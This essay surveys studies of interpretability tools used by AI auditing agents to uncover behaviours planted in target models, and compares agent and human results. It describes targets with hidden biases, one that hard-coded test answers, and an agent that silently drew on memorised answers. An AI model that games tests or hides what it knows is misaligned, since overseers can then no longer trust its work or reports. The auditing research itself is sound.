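The sampling tools get the target to write something other than a normal reply. *Prefilling* makes its reply begin with words the agent chooses, *user sampling* makes it write the user's next message, and *text completion* makes it continue text outside any chat. In the most successful conditions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent received all the outputs. With user sampling, for example, the target that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote messages from invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent checked how the target treated such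 users. The agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it with chat alone.

The helper was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gain of up to 22.5 percentage points didn't come from a more capable model. However, some of it may have come from the agent seeing more of the target's outputs, because one call to the helper could return 100 of them and tool output didn't count towards the 25,000 tokens. No condition controlled for this by giving the agent a helper that wrote batches of ordinary chat messages. More exposure isn't always enough, since agents with 50 of Petri's conversations did worse than agents with chat alone.

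Tools that read the target's internal states helped on some targets. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, and activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14 in 16. Overall, though, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little. Activation oracles are much newer than the logit lens, but they answer in plain language, which may help an agent more than having read about a tool before.

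### Do agents lack training?

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools with informative output often failed to help the agent. They give three possible reasons, some of which resemble a human analyst's lack of training more than others.

Agents often didn't use the tool they were offered. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Low use can hide a real benefit. If a tool raised success by 15 points when used, but agents used it in only a third of runs, the average would rise by 5 points. When agents did use prefilling, they often chose words the target would probably have said anyway. The agent's instructions were to read the tools' documentation but not to use turns on a tool just because it existed, which may have contributed to these problems.

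A human beginner might well behave the same way, and a lesson with good examples would probably help. The helper's prompt is such a lesson, since it explains the technique and lists effective inputs. But the helper also wrote the inputs, so the results don't show how much the lesson alone would help. Researchers could test this by giving the investigator the same advice without changing the tool.

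Agents also treated misleading information as evidence. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used the questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. They found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them. Someone with experience of steering would expect false confessions, so better training might prevent agents from pursuing them. Relying too much on a summary is closer to what the Quizbowl novices did, and they lacked knowledge of the subject more than practice with the computer.

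The agents still had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another target became much more peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this in plain English, but agents still mistook it for sycophancy.

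More practice at reading the tool wouldn't help with a summary that is already easy to read. Like the philosophy students in the logit lens workshop, these agents seem to lack prior skill. A stronger model might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of helper may matter less as agents become more capable, but they tested only one investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Stronger agents on a prediction task

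Karvonen and colleagues, whose August 2026 study found no uplift from three tools, used stronger agents on a narrower task. Each question concerned something unexpected that a target model had done. In one case, Gemma 3 27B read some code and said that a function with parameters named "max" and "min" returned values from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. The agent saw the conversation and a claim that an edit, such as renaming the parameters "a" and "b", would change how often the mistake occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It estimated the probability that the claim was true.

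The researchers knew the answer because they had already made the edit and collected 30 new replies. Renaming the parameters reduced the number of replies with the mistake from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points. They left out the cases in between.

Each agent's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma, and agents could call each tool up to five times. The natural-language autoencoder is a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

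| Available to the agent | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The three agents scored similarly without a tool, so this experiment hardly varied prior skill, and it included no weak agent. Still, the natural-language autoencoder barely changed two agents' scores and lowered Gemini's by 0.139. Researchers who tested only Gemini would have concluded that the tool does serious harm.

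A separate experiment in the same paper compared weak and strong models as readers of explanations. Explanations from target models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak models predict what the target would do, but misled strong models because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Among people, it was the Quizbowl experts who could overrule bad advice, so a pattern found in human novices and experts may not hold for weak and strong models.

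Lack of training doesn't seem to explain why the tools failed here. Karvonen and colleagues rewrote the agent's prompts by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. For an agent, this is roughly equivalent to extra training, and it produced no uplift.

The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, mostly because the descriptions made it more inclined to answer that an edit would have no effect. The descriptions rarely contained what the agent needed, explicitly linking the edited feature to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had an effect.

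Strong agents may also gain less from interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had revealed the cause of a model's odd behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, each model named the cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. But the tool might still help an agent decide which guess is right.

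### A fresh start for every run

If an agent remembers nothing from earlier runs, both carryover terms in the crossover formula are zero, and there are no practice or fatigue effects between sessions. Researchers can test every tool on the same target, so they don't have to match targets for difficulty. They can also run the same agent with and without a tool from an identical starting point, which is impossible with human analysts.

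Carryover returns if an agent can use its memory of earlier runs. The AuditBench agent kept a research log and a file on each suspected behaviour. If a later run could read those notes, its result would depend on which tool the earlier run had used. Researchers can also cause carryover by improving the agent's instructions after watching it struggle with tool A, then testing only tool B with the new instructions. This gives B an unfair advantage.

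Starting each run with a fresh agent also doesn't remove order effects within the run. An agent that reads Petri's summaries before it talks to the target may not ask questions it would otherwise have asked.

### Sixteen runs of one analyst

Sixteen runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 are repeated measurements of one analyst, much like sixteen sessions with a person who forgets each session afterward. They show how consistent that analyst is, but provide little evidence of how much a tool would help a different analyst.

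Suppose tool value varies between agent models with standard deviation $\tau$. If $K$ models each do $R$ runs on each of $T$ targets, with and without the tool, the variance of the average tool value on those targets is about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{KRT},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs of one model on one target. More runs shrink only the second term. In AuditBench, that term contributes a standard error of at most about 2.3 percentage points to the gain of 22.5. If $\tau$ were 10 points, the total standard error for agents in general would be 10.3 points, and a hundred times as many runs would reduce it only to 10.0. Five models with three runs each would reduce it to about 5.1, with slightly fewer runs than AuditBench used.

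Nobody has measured $\tau$ for these tools, so 10 points is only an illustration. Models with similar training may also make similar mistakes, so five of them may provide less evidence than five independent analysts. One model is enough for studying how to equip that model for its own audits.

The number of runs can also make the evidence about targets look stronger than it is. The 896 runs in each condition cover only 14 behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in 17 of 64, so results on a new set of behaviours could be quite different.

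### Answers in the training data

An agent may already know a published target, just as a maintainer knows the company's classifier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers could miss this. The paper's agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, used the logit lens, activation patching and other tools to explain what components do in a *circuit*, a set of components that together perform a task. One well-known circuit in the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

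When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the components and their published roles without running any experiments. During the investigation, it never mentioned that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and some didn't match the published ones. Readers of its reports would therefore have had little reason to suspect that it knew the answers.

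Haklay and colleagues then tested whether the agent relied on the tool results by mixing scrambled values into them. Accuracy barely fell until the scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so the agent wasn't working from memory alone. With less scrambling, it may have filled the gaps from memory or still recognised the pattern in the results.

A tool tends to look less useful when the agent already knows the answer, as it does with human analysts. AuditBench could have this problem in future, because its models are public and the paper lists all 14 behaviours. The agent's instructions also name the target as PRISM-4, a fictional model, so a newer agent might recognise the name and choose its ten guesses from the list. Researchers can rename the target, ask the agent what it knows before the study, or plant new behaviours. Fully scrambled tool output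 would also be a good control, like the sham heat maps in the study by Colin and colleagues.

### Whether the results hold for people

A tool that suits an agent may not suit a person. One call to an AuditBench helper can return 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each, or roughly 10,000 words. An agent can take this in at once, but a person would need about 40 minutes to read it. Conversely, people can scan a heat map in seconds, but an agent may receive it as a long list of numbers. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) scores predictive models by how well agents can interpret them, and leaves future user studies to test how well such scores reflect interpretability for people.

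*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave people and language models the same kind of task. The study examined how a model changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Participants read two short extracts from the model's games and decided which came from later in training, both with and without a hint about how the model's behaviour had changed. Some hints came from sparse autoencoder features and others from a language model's summaries of the games.

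Three language models judged 50 pairs of extracts per hint, and 32 people gave 277 responses across 18 hints. Three of the hints appear under similar names in both sets of results:

| Hint about the model's behaviour | Change in accuracy, language models | Change in accuracy, people |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into "your area" and "my area" | +42 points | +52 points |
| Adopts an imperial persona | +47 points | +35 points |
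| Switches to foreign languages | +34 points | −28 points |

The hint about foreign languages may not have helped people because several of their pairs contained no foreign language. That doesn't explain why accuracy fell, but the fall may be partly chance. With only about 15 responses per hint, each figure for people could easily be off by 30 points. Yan and colleagues also tested hints on language models first and chose promising ones for the human study, so somewhat weaker results in people were to be expected.

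The results for language models and people matched better on which source of hints was more useful. For the language models, 26 of 29 hints based on groups of related features significantly improved accuracy, compared with 3 of 14 hints from summaries. For people, most of the feature-based hints helped, but only one from the summaries did. Three experts had rated the summary hints slightly more helpful on average, at 0.90 out of 1 compared with 0.85 for the feature-based hints. In this study, the language models' performance was a better guide than the experts' ratings to which source would help people.

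The language models here only answered questions about extracts. They didn't choose when to use a tool or what to investigate next, which is where the AuditBench agent had the most trouble. A closer comparison would give people and several different agents the same targets and tools, then check whether the tools rank in the same order for each. If an agent succeeds with a tool, the tool's output must contain usable information, so the tool is worth testing with people. An agent's failure is harder to interpret, because a person might have used the tool more often or followed up a clue that the agent missed.
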